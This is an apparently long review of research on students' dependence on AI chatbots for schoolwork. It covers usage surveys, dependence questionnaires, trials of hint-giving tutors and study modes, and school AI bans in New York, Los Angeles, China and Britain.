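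These figures count conversations, so a student who pastes in 30 questions a week counts 30 times as much as one who asks a single question. Computer science students also had more than their share of the conversations, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. A direct request isn't always outsourcing. When students asked for the answers to multiple-choice questions, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the questions came from a practice test or a take-home exam. Long conversations aren't always better, since a student who asks for solved homework "with explanations" may go back and forth several times while Claude does most of the thinking.

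Newer studies are smaller, and their results differ. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* used GPT-5 to sort 500 conversations. Students ignored the chatbot's guidance in 49% of cases, reworded their question to get around it in 21% and asked outright for the answer in 18%. In *AI in the Wild* (2026), by contrast, 269 students on a Fourier analysis course handed in their chats, and the usable ones averaged about nine turns. Students may behave better when they know somebody will read their chats. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026), only 23 of 68 students reported using a chatbot for any assignment, although the rules allowed disclosed use.

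*Teens in the AI Era* (Common Sense Media, 2026) reports that 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and that 63% of those who use AI get answers to schoolwork from it. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before a teacher, counsellor or parent.

### Keen students and struggling students

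*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that students who know a lot about technology use chatbots most wisely. It surveyed 299 science and technology students at five North American universities about their trust in AI, their use of it and their habits in coursework. Students who trusted AI more used it more, and heavier users reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand why things work. In the researchers' model, a student whose use is one standard deviation (SD) above average is 0.66 SD below average in reflection, 0.41 SD below in critical thinking and 0.21 SD below in the need to understand.

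Choudhuri and colleagues found that students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers tended to use AI more, and that people who used AI more reflected less. They describe the technology enthusiasts as more prone to disengage, but they didn't test whether the same amount of chatbot use harms these students more than others.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent, which makes the evidence about confident students weaker than it looks. Students who were more confident with computers used chatbots roughly 0.1 SD more. Each additional SD of use was associated with 0.66 SD less reflection, so their greater use should mean about 0.07 SD less reflection, but the paper reports 0.17.

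Neither more years at university nor more experience with AI made a significant difference to these links. Choudhuri and colleagues take this as a sign that students don't become careful users through time or experience alone. They may be right, but a survey of 299 people split into two groups could easily miss a modest protective effect. The students also answered everything in one questionnaire, so perhaps reflective students choose to use AI less. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they can report only associations.

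Favero and colleagues, on the other hand, expect students with low self-efficacy to be most at risk. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because confidence with computers is different from confidence in a subject. A student can be sure that she can get a good essay from a chatbot but doubt that she could write one herself. In the survey of workers by Lee's team, confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself were also linked to critical thinking in opposite directions.

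The role of prior attainment is harder to determine. Struggling students have more reason to ask chatbots for answers, yet in the Chinese county the pupils with the best marks lost most. Strong pupils could lose more even if they ask less often, because they may have been learning more from the homework they skip.

Part of the Chinese gap may also come from how the losses were calculated. Strömberg and colleagues express them as a share of the average mark among pupils without AI. If they used the same average for every group, say 100 points, a typical pupil in the top third might start at 115 and one in the bottom third at 85. If the first then lost 24 points and the second lost 16, they would have lost similar shares of their own marks, 21% and 19%.

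The age groups that use chatbots most may also not be the most vulnerable. A Swedish survey of 5,894 students, cited in *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026), found that master's students used chatbots more than undergraduates did, and that technology and engineering students used them most. In the ALEKS data, ten-year-olds showed no detectable change in behaviour. But the younger pupils in the Chinese study lost more than the older ones, as Winthrop's idea of stunting would predict.

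### What dependence scales measure

Many studies of who is at risk use a questionnaire to score each student's "AI dependence." *Effect of GenAI Dependency on University Students’ Academic Achievement* describes how researchers built one. They wrote 20 statements and removed four that overlapped after experts reviewed them. They checked the wording in interviews with 30 students. They then tested the remaining statements on 150 more students and dropped another four because answers to those correlated too weakly with answers to the rest.

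This procedure makes a scale consistent, but it can't show that the scale measures dependence, because twelve statements about enjoying chatbots could pass the same checks.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, built a 22-item scale with four parts. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives a sample statement from each, paraphrased here:

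| Part of the scale | Sample statement | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | I feel uneasy or insecure without AI | Distress |
| Functional | I give AI almost all my academic tasks because it does them faster and better | Heavy use |
| Cognitive | I often ask for answers before thinking for myself | Habit |
| Loss of control | I have tried to cut down but never managed it for long | Compulsion |

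A student who calmly delegates everything to AI could get the same total as one who seldom uses it but panics without it, though the two would need very different help. None of these statements covers whether the student could still do the work alone.

Other scales measure different mixtures. *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education* uses one based on a test for internet addiction, but it includes the statement that AI has become an indispensable "external brain", which Andy Clark might agree with without seeing a problem. The scale in *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI*, which 1,869 Chinese students completed, covers distress, negative consequences and withdrawal. The scale in *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* comes closest to measuring dependence as defined here, because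 it includes statements like "tasks become more difficult without AI". However, it records students' opinions of themselves, which can be wrong, as when the students in Türkiye misjudged what they had learned.

A few scales include the harm that researchers want to explain. One item in *The impact of university students' AI attitudes on AI-assisted creativity* is about reading and thinking less deeply after using AI. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* uses a scale that covers reduced confidence without confirmation from AI. If students who score high on it also have low self-efficacy, this is partly because the scale covers confidence.

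So the scale a study used matters when deciding whether to act on its list of risk factors. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, a survey of 1,258 Chinese students, identifies social motives and the wish to escape as crucial. One of the five items on its scale is feeling anxious when AI is unavailable. The wish to escape may well explain that anxiety, but it seems less likely to explain why a student has a chatbot do a maths worksheet.

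Companies' surveys can measure dependence more crudely. In *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can’t* (2026), Fizz, a social media app for students, calls its heaviest AI users dependent because 67.6% of them expect schoolwork to be much harder without AI, compared with 4.4% of students who never use it. But students who never use AI would lose nothing without it, so the comparison mostly shows that students expect to miss a tool they use.

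Zeineb Farhat, of the ISC business school in Paris, interviewed 45 people aged 18 to 25 who used ChatGPT every day. According to IT之家's *研究：用户过度依赖ChatGPT可能导致独立思考能力下降* (2026), a Chinese news report, some felt that their attention and memory had got worse and that they doubted their own decisions more, and some became uneasy when ChatGPT was down. People who used it selectively, to bounce ideas around, said they had become more confident and creative. These are self-reports from daily users, with no comparison group, and the self-doubt may have come before the heavy use.

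### Why students who see the risk carry on

Many students use AI for homework despite believing that it harms critical thinking, so ignorance of the risk can't be the whole explanation. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports surveys by RAND, an American research organisation, in which the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. The share who think that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking also rose, from 54% to 67% over ten months. *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, a summary from California's school boards association (CSBA), puts that share at 78% among students who don't use AI and 60% among those who do. This means that about 37% of all students use AI for homework and believe that such use harms critical thinking.

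Schwartz warned in Education Week (2026) that believing in the harm doesn't prove it. A student may also believe in the harm without thinking it applies to her. According to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026), 75% of female students were worried, compared with 59% of male students. Worry may make some of them more careful, but the survey can't show that.

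Students also have good short-term reasons to keep relying on chatbots. Suppose a student working alone would get 70 for homework and 70 in the exam. With a chatbot, she gets 90 for homework but learns less and gets 60 in the exam. If homework counts for 60% of the course, using the chatbot raises her final mark from 70 to 78. If it counts for 20%, her mark falls to 66. With these invented numbers, the chatbot raises her final mark whenever homework is worth more than a third of the course. Choudhuri and colleagues similarly suggest that delegating may be a rational response to courses that reward efficiency and do little to discourage shallow work.

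Grades can't fully explain this dependence, though. Many pupils in the Chinese county seem to have let chatbots do their homework even with entrance exams ahead of them. They may not have noticed how much less they were learning. They also got the free time immediately, while the consequences came months or years later.

Deadlines increase the immediate reward of getting answers from a chatbot. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, the same students wrote messages 36 to 96% shorter during assessments than at other times, and shifted from exploring ideas to extracting answers. So a student who uses a chatbot well early in the term may have it do the work when a deadline is near, and a survey that sorts students into careful and careless types would not detect this change.

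### What everyone else seems to be doing

Classmates add pressure of their own. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, 332 students about to start there and a national sample of 1,003 college students. These are the national results, as reported by Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*:

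| Use of AI | Students who say they do it | Students who say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying AI text with little editing | 8% | 50% |
| Getting problem-set answers without taking time to understand them | 11% | 49% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Summarising readings | 39% | 60% |
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |

Students could be answering honestly about both themselves and their peers. If 11% of students copy problem-set answers and each student knows the habits of six classmates, the chance of knowing at least one copier is about 50%. But by the same reasoning, nearly every student should know someone who asks AI to explain concepts, and only 58% say their peers do. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon therefore can't rule out that students report the worst behaviour they have seen, but they note that the self-reported and peer-reported rates match well for other uses.

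They think students' reluctance to admit cheating is undoubtedly part of the explanation, and the denials that some of the ALEKS researchers met in their earlier study support this. Students may also overestimate how much others cheat. In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 78% of students said they usually or always follow the rules on AI, while 80% thought their peers follow them only sometimes or less. The university compares this to how students overestimate their classmates' drinking.

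Believing that classmates use chatbots can push a student to use one too, even if the belief is mistaken. Dartmouth (2026) reports that 39% of its national sample feel they have to use AI because their peers do, and 70% say AI has made take-home work unfair. Among Dartmouth's own undergraduates, 40% feel that pressure, compared with 14% of incoming students. The two groups are different people, but the gap suggests that much of the pressure starts at college. If chatbots raise a class's average essay mark from 65 to 80, a student who gets 70 without one goes from above average to well below it.

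This may be why people keep using AI even when they would like to be rid of it. In the Fizz survey, 55.7% of students said they would ban AI permanently, including one in five of those who use it several times a day. The exact figure is not very reliable, because 9,727 people answered the first question and only 5,282 reached the last. Still, a student can consistently want everyone to stop using AI and refuse to be the only one who stops.

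Schools and universities give students mixed signals about AI. K-12 Dive reports that only about a third of American middle- and high-school students report a schoolwide rule on using it for homework, and that most consider it cheating only if they get the answers directly. FutureEd notes that many professors warn against using AI for classwork while their universities give students free access to premium chatbots. AI companies compete for these deals. According to The Decoder, Northeastern University and the London School of Economics use Anthropic's education product, while Oxford and Columbia use OpenAI's.

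Students often get access to AI without much teaching in how to use it, and 79% of those in Dartmouth's national sample say they mostly taught themselves. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) reports a University of Southern California study that found most students used tools like ChatGPT to shortcut assignments unless their professors actively guided them.

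## Can a chatbot be designed to prevent dependence?

If students use chatbots to save effort, designers can build chatbots that save them less. Such a chatbot might hold back answers, ask for the student's own attempt first, or show her how much of the work it is doing. In several trials, students who used chatbots like these did as well as or better than students without AI on unaided tests. But the best results come from settings where a teacher or researcher made sure students used the tool. At home, a student who wants the answer can open an ordinary chatbot instead.

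### How the designs work

The most common way to design a chatbot to prevent dependence is to have it give hints. Suppose a student asks whether a coat returns to its old price if a shop cuts the price by 20% and then raises the new price by 20%. An answer-giving chatbot replies, "No. A £100 coat drops to £80, and 20% of £80 is £16, so it ends up at £96." A hint-giving chatbot replies, "Try it with a £100 coat. What does it cost after the cut?" The student says £80, the chatbot asks what 20% of that is, and she works out the final price of £96. She does all the arithmetic herself, but the chatbot gave her the idea of trying £100, which was probably the hardest part.

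Once she has £96, the chatbot can also ask her to explain why the rise was smaller than the cut. If she can say that the rise was 20% of a smaller number, she will probably manage the next problem. Explaining may also help her judge how well she understands, as it seemed to in the experiment by Eleftheriou's group.

A stricter design gives no help until the student has written something. This student might write that the coat is back at its old price because the two changes cancel out. The chatbot can then respond to that mistake. A hint about a £100 coat might have led her to the right answer without her noticing what was wrong with her first idea.

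Another approach leaves the answers available but tells students how much they are relying on the chatbot. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) imagine a student who keeps asking for help with integration problems in calculus. The chatbot solves the latest problem, then tells her that it has solved five for her this week and made the difficult choice each time. It offers her practice on that step.

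A chatbot can also be designed to gradually reduce its help. It might work through the first problem completely, leave the last step of the second to the student, and leave more of each later problem to her until she is working alone. Teachers have long done this with worked examples. This method targets dependence most directly, but trials of chatbots that use it are hard to find. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* recommends a cruder obstacle, limiting copying and pasting.

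### Trials of purpose-built tutors

The best-known test is the Harvard physics experiment that the OECD cites for a gain of 0.63 standard deviations. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran it in autumn 2023 and published it in 2025. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes how 194 students took two lessons in consecutive weeks. One group had the first lesson in class while the other worked at home with the AI tutor, and they swapped for the second. The classes used active learning, in which students work on problems together before the lecturer explains them, so the tutor was compared with a strong teaching method.

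According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the researchers told the tutor to keep its replies to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try the problem before it gave the answer. They also gave it the correct solutions and the feedback that Kestin planned to use in class. In the preliminary results, students averaged 4.4 on a test after using the tutor and 3.6 after attending the class. The Gazette reports that students gained about twice as much from the tutor as from the class, which implies an average starting score of around 2.8.

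The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can teach a new topic well, but weaker evidence about dependence, because each student had only one lesson with the tutor, worked under supervision over Zoom and took the test straight afterwards. No group used ordinary ChatGPT for the same lesson, so the results may be due to the instructions, the prepared solutions or the chance to work at one's own pace. When Kestin tried the tutor on homework, he saw signs that it helped with basic problems but not advanced ones.

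*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by Google and the maths platform Eedi, compared three kinds of help given to 165 British pupils when they got a question wrong: a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with an AI tutor whose messages a human checked before sending. On the first question of the next topic, pupils answered correctly 56.2% of the time after a written hint, 60.7% after a human tutor and 66.2% after the AI. The AI's lead over the written hints is clear, but its lead over the human tutors could be due to chance.

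The human tutors approved about three-quarters of the AI's messages with little or no change. They most often stepped in to change the pace, because pupils lost patience with the questions. One tutor described the AI pressing a child to explain an answer when the child just wanted to leave. Such pupils might give up on an AI tutor altogether if no human were there to cut the questioning short.

The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging about ordinary courses. It covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. They randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term, and compared the results with the same classes' results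 in earlier years. In exams taken without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.32 SD (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59) in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD in the analysis of whole classes.

Students in the waiting classes presumably had ordinary chatbots at home, so this trial is closer than most to the choice a university faces. Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. But the average class used AI for three purposes, such as exam practice, role-play and finding course materials, and the trial was too small to show which of them helped. One instructor's chatbot still gave answers away after the instructor rewrote its instructions several times.

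Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish experiment. The team thinks the new trial went better because instructors knew their students and could adjust the tools as they went along. That is plausible, though the trial did not compare these tools with ones designed by outsiders. Microsoft's review cites a study that found only eight of 29 educational systems built on language models had involved teachers or students in their design.

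Changing the student's approach may work as well as changing the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a short lesson in Esperanto and then about 20 minutes of practice. In an unaided test, students with unrestricted ChatGPT scored about the same as students who could only browse the web (a difference of 0.09 SD). Students given the same ChatGPT and brief written guidance on using it to learn scored 0.86 SD higher than the browsing group. This was one supervised session, and students may forget such advice by the following week.

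### When students take the proof in pieces

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) studied two tools in a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University. One was a chatbot instructed to give hints but not complete proofs. The other accepted only a written attempt, then highlighted its weak passages and commented on them. The researchers randomly assigned 153 students to get access to both tools after either the first or the second midterm exam.

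The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework while it alone had the tools. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, it scored about 2.5 points lower than the other group after adjustment for earlier scores, but chance could explain the difference. The plausible range runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7, so the tools are unlikely to have helped much in the exam and could have done some harm. Both comparisons are randomised, but they can't show which tool was better because students got the two together.

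The other main result is only a correlation. After the second midterm, all students had both tools and chose how much to use them. Among students with similar earlier scores and self-efficacy, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the third midterm. Requests for feedback on written attempts showed no such link. Students with low self-efficacy used both tools more, and students may send more messages because they have started to struggle between the two exams.

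*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), a shorter paper on the same course, warns readers not to conclude that the chatbot lowered scores. The longer paper still recommends against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. This recommendation goes further than the evidence, since the researchers acknowledge that their two correlations do not show that the tools had different effects.

The conversations are a better reason to worry about hints. In a sample of 80 sessions, two coders found that the chatbot always followed its instruction to withhold answers. But students could get much of a proof one step at a time. In one exchange, a student ignored the guiding questions and wrote "I don't know, tell me", and the chatbot supplied the next step. The student then demanded the answer and got the step after that. Of the 106 students who used the chatbot in this period, 51 began at least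 one session by asking for a full answer.

Hints can also be wrong. Another student was working out how many five-card hands contain exactly two Jacks. The student chose the Jacks, then three different ranks for the remaining cards and a suit for each, which gives 84,480 hands. The right total is 103,776, because the remaining cards can include a pair or three of a kind. The chatbot suggested that the method counted too many hands, when it counted too few. A wrong hint can do more harm than no hint, because it sends the student looking in the wrong place. The chatbot ran on a model from 2024, and newer models should make fewer such mistakes.

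A better test of hints would give one group hints and another group answers. The Turkish experiment did this, and students who used its guarded tutor avoided the exam loss. Chen and colleagues describe a 90-minute programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026) that was less favourable to hints. Students with either a hint-giving tutor or unrestricted ChatGPT did better on the exercise than students without AI, but neither group learned significantly more than those without it.

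### Telling people how much they hand over

Maier and colleagues tested feedback on reliance in August 2026 with 704 adults in the UK. Everyone practised on ten fraction problems and then solved six more without help. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups, one of which had no AI. People in the other four had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request, and they knew the final test would be unaided.

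Two of these four groups got feedback after each practice problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice in the next problem, but it did not tell them how much help to ask for. Two groups, one of which also got feedback, earned more points for doing more of the work themselves. A correct answer was worth 10 points with no help or only guidance, 5 after asking for an intermediate result and 1 after asking for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

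| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score in the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

Across the two groups with feedback, people asked for the full answer on about one problem in nine, compared with one in six across the two AI groups without it. People who got feedback also scored about 5.5 points (0.17 SD) higher on the test. The reward had no clear effect on either outcome. It made people use the assistant less, but when they used it, they still mostly asked for the answer. Maier and colleagues think the reward discouraged people from seeking help without showing them which kinds of help were useful.

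The evidence for feedback is weaker than this sounds. The researchers said in advance that they would use one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-sided tests, both effects of feedback would narrowly miss statistical significance. The groups with feedback also did no better than people who had practised without AI, so at best the feedback prevented a loss. Even that loss is uncertain, because chance could explain the gap between 62% and 65%.

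The assistant did not give full answers by default, which may have limited the harm in every group. Fewer than 40% of people in the AI-only group ever asked for one. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, people could get an answer by typing "answer?", and they did worse afterwards. Most had mainly wanted answers. Maier and colleagues suspect that having to ask explicitly put people off, but they did not compare their assistant with one that gave answers straight away.

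Feedback seems to have interrupted a habit. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one too 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. If dependence grows because each request makes the next more likely, this is a good place to intervene. But the feedback did not measurably improve people's judgement of their own ability, which was how it was supposed to work. Perhaps it worked only because people felt watched. The test came minutes after the practice, so nobody knows whether the effect would last through a week of homework.

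### The learning modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The best-known chatbots now have modes that use some of these methods. According to a company blog, Glasp's *AI Study Modes Compared* (2026), in June 2026 ChatGPT's study mode was free on every plan, Gemini's Guided Learning was free with limits, and any Claude user could turn on learning mode in the settings.

*Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes two chatbot modes for learning. Study mode leads the student through a problem with questions and hints, while Guided Learning explains a concept gradually and checks understanding with short questions. Claude's learning mode also relies on guiding questions, according to Maier and colleagues.

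Study mode is ordinary ChatGPT with extra instructions, which OpenAI wrote with teachers and other specialists. The early version could be clumsy. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* (Furze, 2025), an educator asked for help understanding the word "synecdoche" and got a barrage of questions and then a quiz before he could reply.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Some used ChatGPT's study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes, and others used Google and YouTube without AI. The study mode group scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. Because the comparison group had no AI, the study can't show whether study mode is better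 for learning than ordinary ChatGPT.

Google and its partner Fab AI tested Guided Learning in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that classes with Guided Learning used it in half of their maths lessons for about eight weeks and gained 0.258 standard deviations (SD) more than the other classes. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Stronger pupils benefited more, with an estimated gain of about 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one SD above average and only about 0.06 SD for a pupil who started one SD below.

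These pupils worked in pairs, with a teacher who introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. They focused on getting direct answers in only 5% of their conversations, far less than in most records of students working alone. This is probably largely because they had a teacher and a partner. The trial is good evidence for using Guided Learning in lessons, but we can't conclude much from it about homework.

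Companies ran both trials. There seems to be no published trial of Claude's learning mode, and no independent trial of any of the three modes with students who work alone and can leave whenever they like. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was working with the University of Tartu and Stanford on a months-long study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students.

### Will students choose the harder tool?

*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a chatbot that a university instructor built for a class of about fifteen, which asked questions and withheld answers. It was excellent for students willing to engage and useless for those who wanted the answer, because an ordinary model was "two browser tabs away". Study mode has the same weakness, since a bored or frustrated student can switch to ordinary ChatGPT. Furze wondered whether universities might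 one day make study mode mandatory through their course software, but students could still open an ordinary model in another tab.

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 programming students three short tasks and a chatbot that offered explanations but no code. They included a "See Solution" button that removed this restriction, to see who would use it. Half of the students used it for at least one task, and 14% used it for all three. Students said they used it because they were stuck, short of time, lacking in self-control or curious.

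Students who asked for all three solutions averaged 66 in the course's supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never asked. Those who asked once or twice did about as well as those who never did. The weakest quarter of students were twice as likely as the strongest to ask for all three. The students who most needed the practice were therefore the most likely to skip it, though the study can't show that skipping it lowered their marks.

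The share of students who pressed the button could be misleading in either direction. The instructors had told students they were welcome to use it, and the tasks counted for a tiny part of the course mark, so some who pressed it might have worked harder on something important. Others may have got their solutions from ChatGPT, where the researchers couldn't see them. About half of the students used the button whether they started on the last day or several days before, and only those who started on the first day used it clearly less.

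Students will sometimes choose a tool that takes more effort. In the proof course, 90 of 152 students asked for feedback on their own written attempts, although they also had a chatbot that required no attempt. The feedback drew on the instructors' solutions and could help students improve their homework before they handed it in. A tool that takes more effort may need to offer something students can't easily get elsewhere. Otherwise, few are likely to use it. The Google team in Sierra Leone notes that voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5%.

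Chatbot companies could reduce switching by making their ordinary products behave more like tutors. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train this behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. The company also accepts that the standard version of ChatGPT can serve as an "answer machine", according to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026).

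Little direct evidence shows how companies weigh learning against convenience, but their incentives seem mixed. Most people who ask a chatbot to write an email want the email, and they would soon switch to a competitor if it replied with guiding questions. Even among students, the first company to make answers harder to get would probably lose users to the others. But companies also want to sell to schools and universities, which gives them a reason to show that their products teach. OpenAI and Google have both run trials for this purpose.

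Feedback on reliance may suit these incentives better than withholding answers, because a student who still gets her answer has less reason to leave. Maier and colleagues suggest that general-purpose chatbots could provide this feedback by default. However, the chatbot would have to recognise when somebody is trying to learn, and the company would have to tell some of its most frequent users that they may be relying on its product too much.

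## What have schools and governments done, and does it work?

Unlike a chatbot's designer, a school can stop students from switching to another chatbot, at least during lessons. Schools and governments also decide what counts towards a grade, what students learn about AI and which tools schools buy. They have used all of these powers, but almost nobody has measured whether students know more as a result. One of the few controlled tests, of a two-hour workshop in a French school, measured how well pupils worked with a chatbot but not what they could do without one.

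### Bans in class

In September 2026, New York City began a one-year moratorium on the use of generative AI by pupils from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade (about age 13). It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's public school pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. The city makes exceptions for assistive technology that pupils with disabilities need, for pupils learning English, and for career courses such as computer science.

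CNN's *Nation's largest school district bans AI in the classroom through 8th grade* (2026) reports that New York City blocks ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in high schools. Up to 50,000 high-school students, roughly one in six, may still use one of five approved tools with a teacher present. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, students are expected to use Edia, which coaches them through maths and asks them to explain their reasoning, for 20 minutes a week, in class and never for homework. The expected time for Quill, which supports close reading, is 15 minutes a week. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that none of the five tools is a chatbot, but Gould's *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (2026) reports that some of them include one.

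Kamar Samuels, who runs New York City's schools, argues that children learn by getting hard problems wrong and trying again, which is close to Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties. Mayor Mamdani added at the launch that he had yet to see a study showing benefits for pupils this young, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). His concern about sponsors is reasonable, since Google took part in the AI tutor trials in both Britain and Sierra Leone.

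But the evidence of harm also comes mostly from older students. The Chinese exam records start at grade 7, and the ALEKS records show no detectable change in how ten-year-olds work. There is very little evidence either way for seven-year-olds, so the moratorium is a precaution. Whether it is sensible depends mostly on what pupils lose because of it.

Los Angeles went further on the same day, pausing generative AI for a year on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) describes software that blocks the tools on students' laptops and tablets, and reports that the decision surprised the school board. Both cities had already blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but they were moving towards looser rules by August 2023, so those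 bans were too short to reveal much about learning.

China's rules are stricter for younger pupils. In guidelines from May 2025, the Ministry of Education told schools not to let primary pupils use open-ended text generators on their own, though teachers may use them in class. The guidelines also forbid pupils to hand in a chatbot's output as their own homework. The exam records from the county in central China end a month later, too soon to show whether the guidelines helped. Most of the county's pupils were using AI by then, so the rules would be hard to enforce.

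In Britain, the education minister Paul Waugh said in November 2026 that schools should not use AI chatbots, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). He was answering a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots", and his answer did not ban them. His department told Parliament in March that it was running trials of AI tutors to find out how they affect attainment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Education* (2026), so Waugh may have meant general-purpose chatbots. Tes' *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026) reports that the government is also working on a code of practice for educational technology.

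None of these restrictions seems to have produced data on learning so far. New York has promised to study its own, but the moratorium started in every school at once, so the city has no schools without it for comparison. High schools apply for the pilots and officials choose among them, so the pilot schools may differ from the rest. The district is still developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan", and an advisory group of teachers, parents, students and others will make recommendations in April 2027, before the school year ends. If more high schools apply than the city can take, it could choose between them by lottery, which would cost almost nothing and make the pilots a proper experiment.

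### What a school ban can't reach

At the New York launch, a reporter pointed out that students use AI at home to cheat. Samuels replied that the city would help teachers deal with this and that talking with parents was important. Teachers told Gould's news organisation that AI use in homework is widespread but hard to prove. Officials say it should carry the same penalties as plagiarism, up to suspension, but teachers can't fairly suspend a student without knowing who wrote the essay.

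Suppose an eighth-grader used AI for 15 minutes a week in class and two hours a week on homework. A classroom ban would remove only 15 of those 135 minutes, or 11%, and those are the minutes when a teacher was watching. In the Chinese county, the damage seems to have come mainly from students having AI do their homework, which a classroom ban would hardly have reduced.

A block on chatbots on school laptops, as in Los Angeles, may still work at home, but it doesn't cover a pupil's phone. Chatbot companies could do more. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that several Chinese companies had switched off picture recognition during the college entrance exam to stop people from photographing questions to get answers. That is practical for a few hours a year, but to do the same for homework, a company would have to know which users were pupils or turn the feature off for adults too every evening.

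Schools can also move practice into lessons, where a chatbot ban does work. But an hour of supervised algebra problems replaces an hour of other teaching.

### Who could lose from a ban

People who favour AI in schools told Gould that the bans deprive children of skills they will need, and that school is the best place to learn to use AI because teachers are there to help. The head of the industry group Tech:NYC praised New York's policy but wants high-school students to get more than an hour a week with career tools, according to Fortune (2026).

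A more serious worry is pupils who have nobody else to ask. Well-off parents can hire a tutor, but a child whose parents work in the evenings or don't speak the language she learns in may have only the chatbot. Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (2026) reports that England's education department hopes AI tutoring will help disadvantaged pupils, but that the tutors' professional body fears the tools will lack human oversight. According to Patsy McGlone's *Artificial Intelligence educational support* (2026), Northern Ireland's education minister similarly thinks AI could improve support for children with special educational needs, including those in rural areas.

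A school ban could even make things worse for these pupils. It would end supervised chatbot use, where several trials found gains, but pupils could still use chatbots unsupervised, and exam records suggest losses from that.

Struggling students have often gained least from AI, which weakens this case. In Sierra Leone and at Middlebury, weaker students gained much less than stronger ones, and the weakest of Kapoor's programming students were the most likely to ask for every solution. AI may therefore help stronger students more in practice, even though it could in principle help struggling students most.

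New York's exceptions cover some of these pupils, but not a nine-year-old who is simply behind in maths and has no help at home. The objection is reasonable when a ban also covers purpose-built tutors that a teacher supervises. It is a much weaker defence of ordinary chatbots in class, which have done less well in experiments and most pupils can use at home anyway.

### Changing what counts towards the grade

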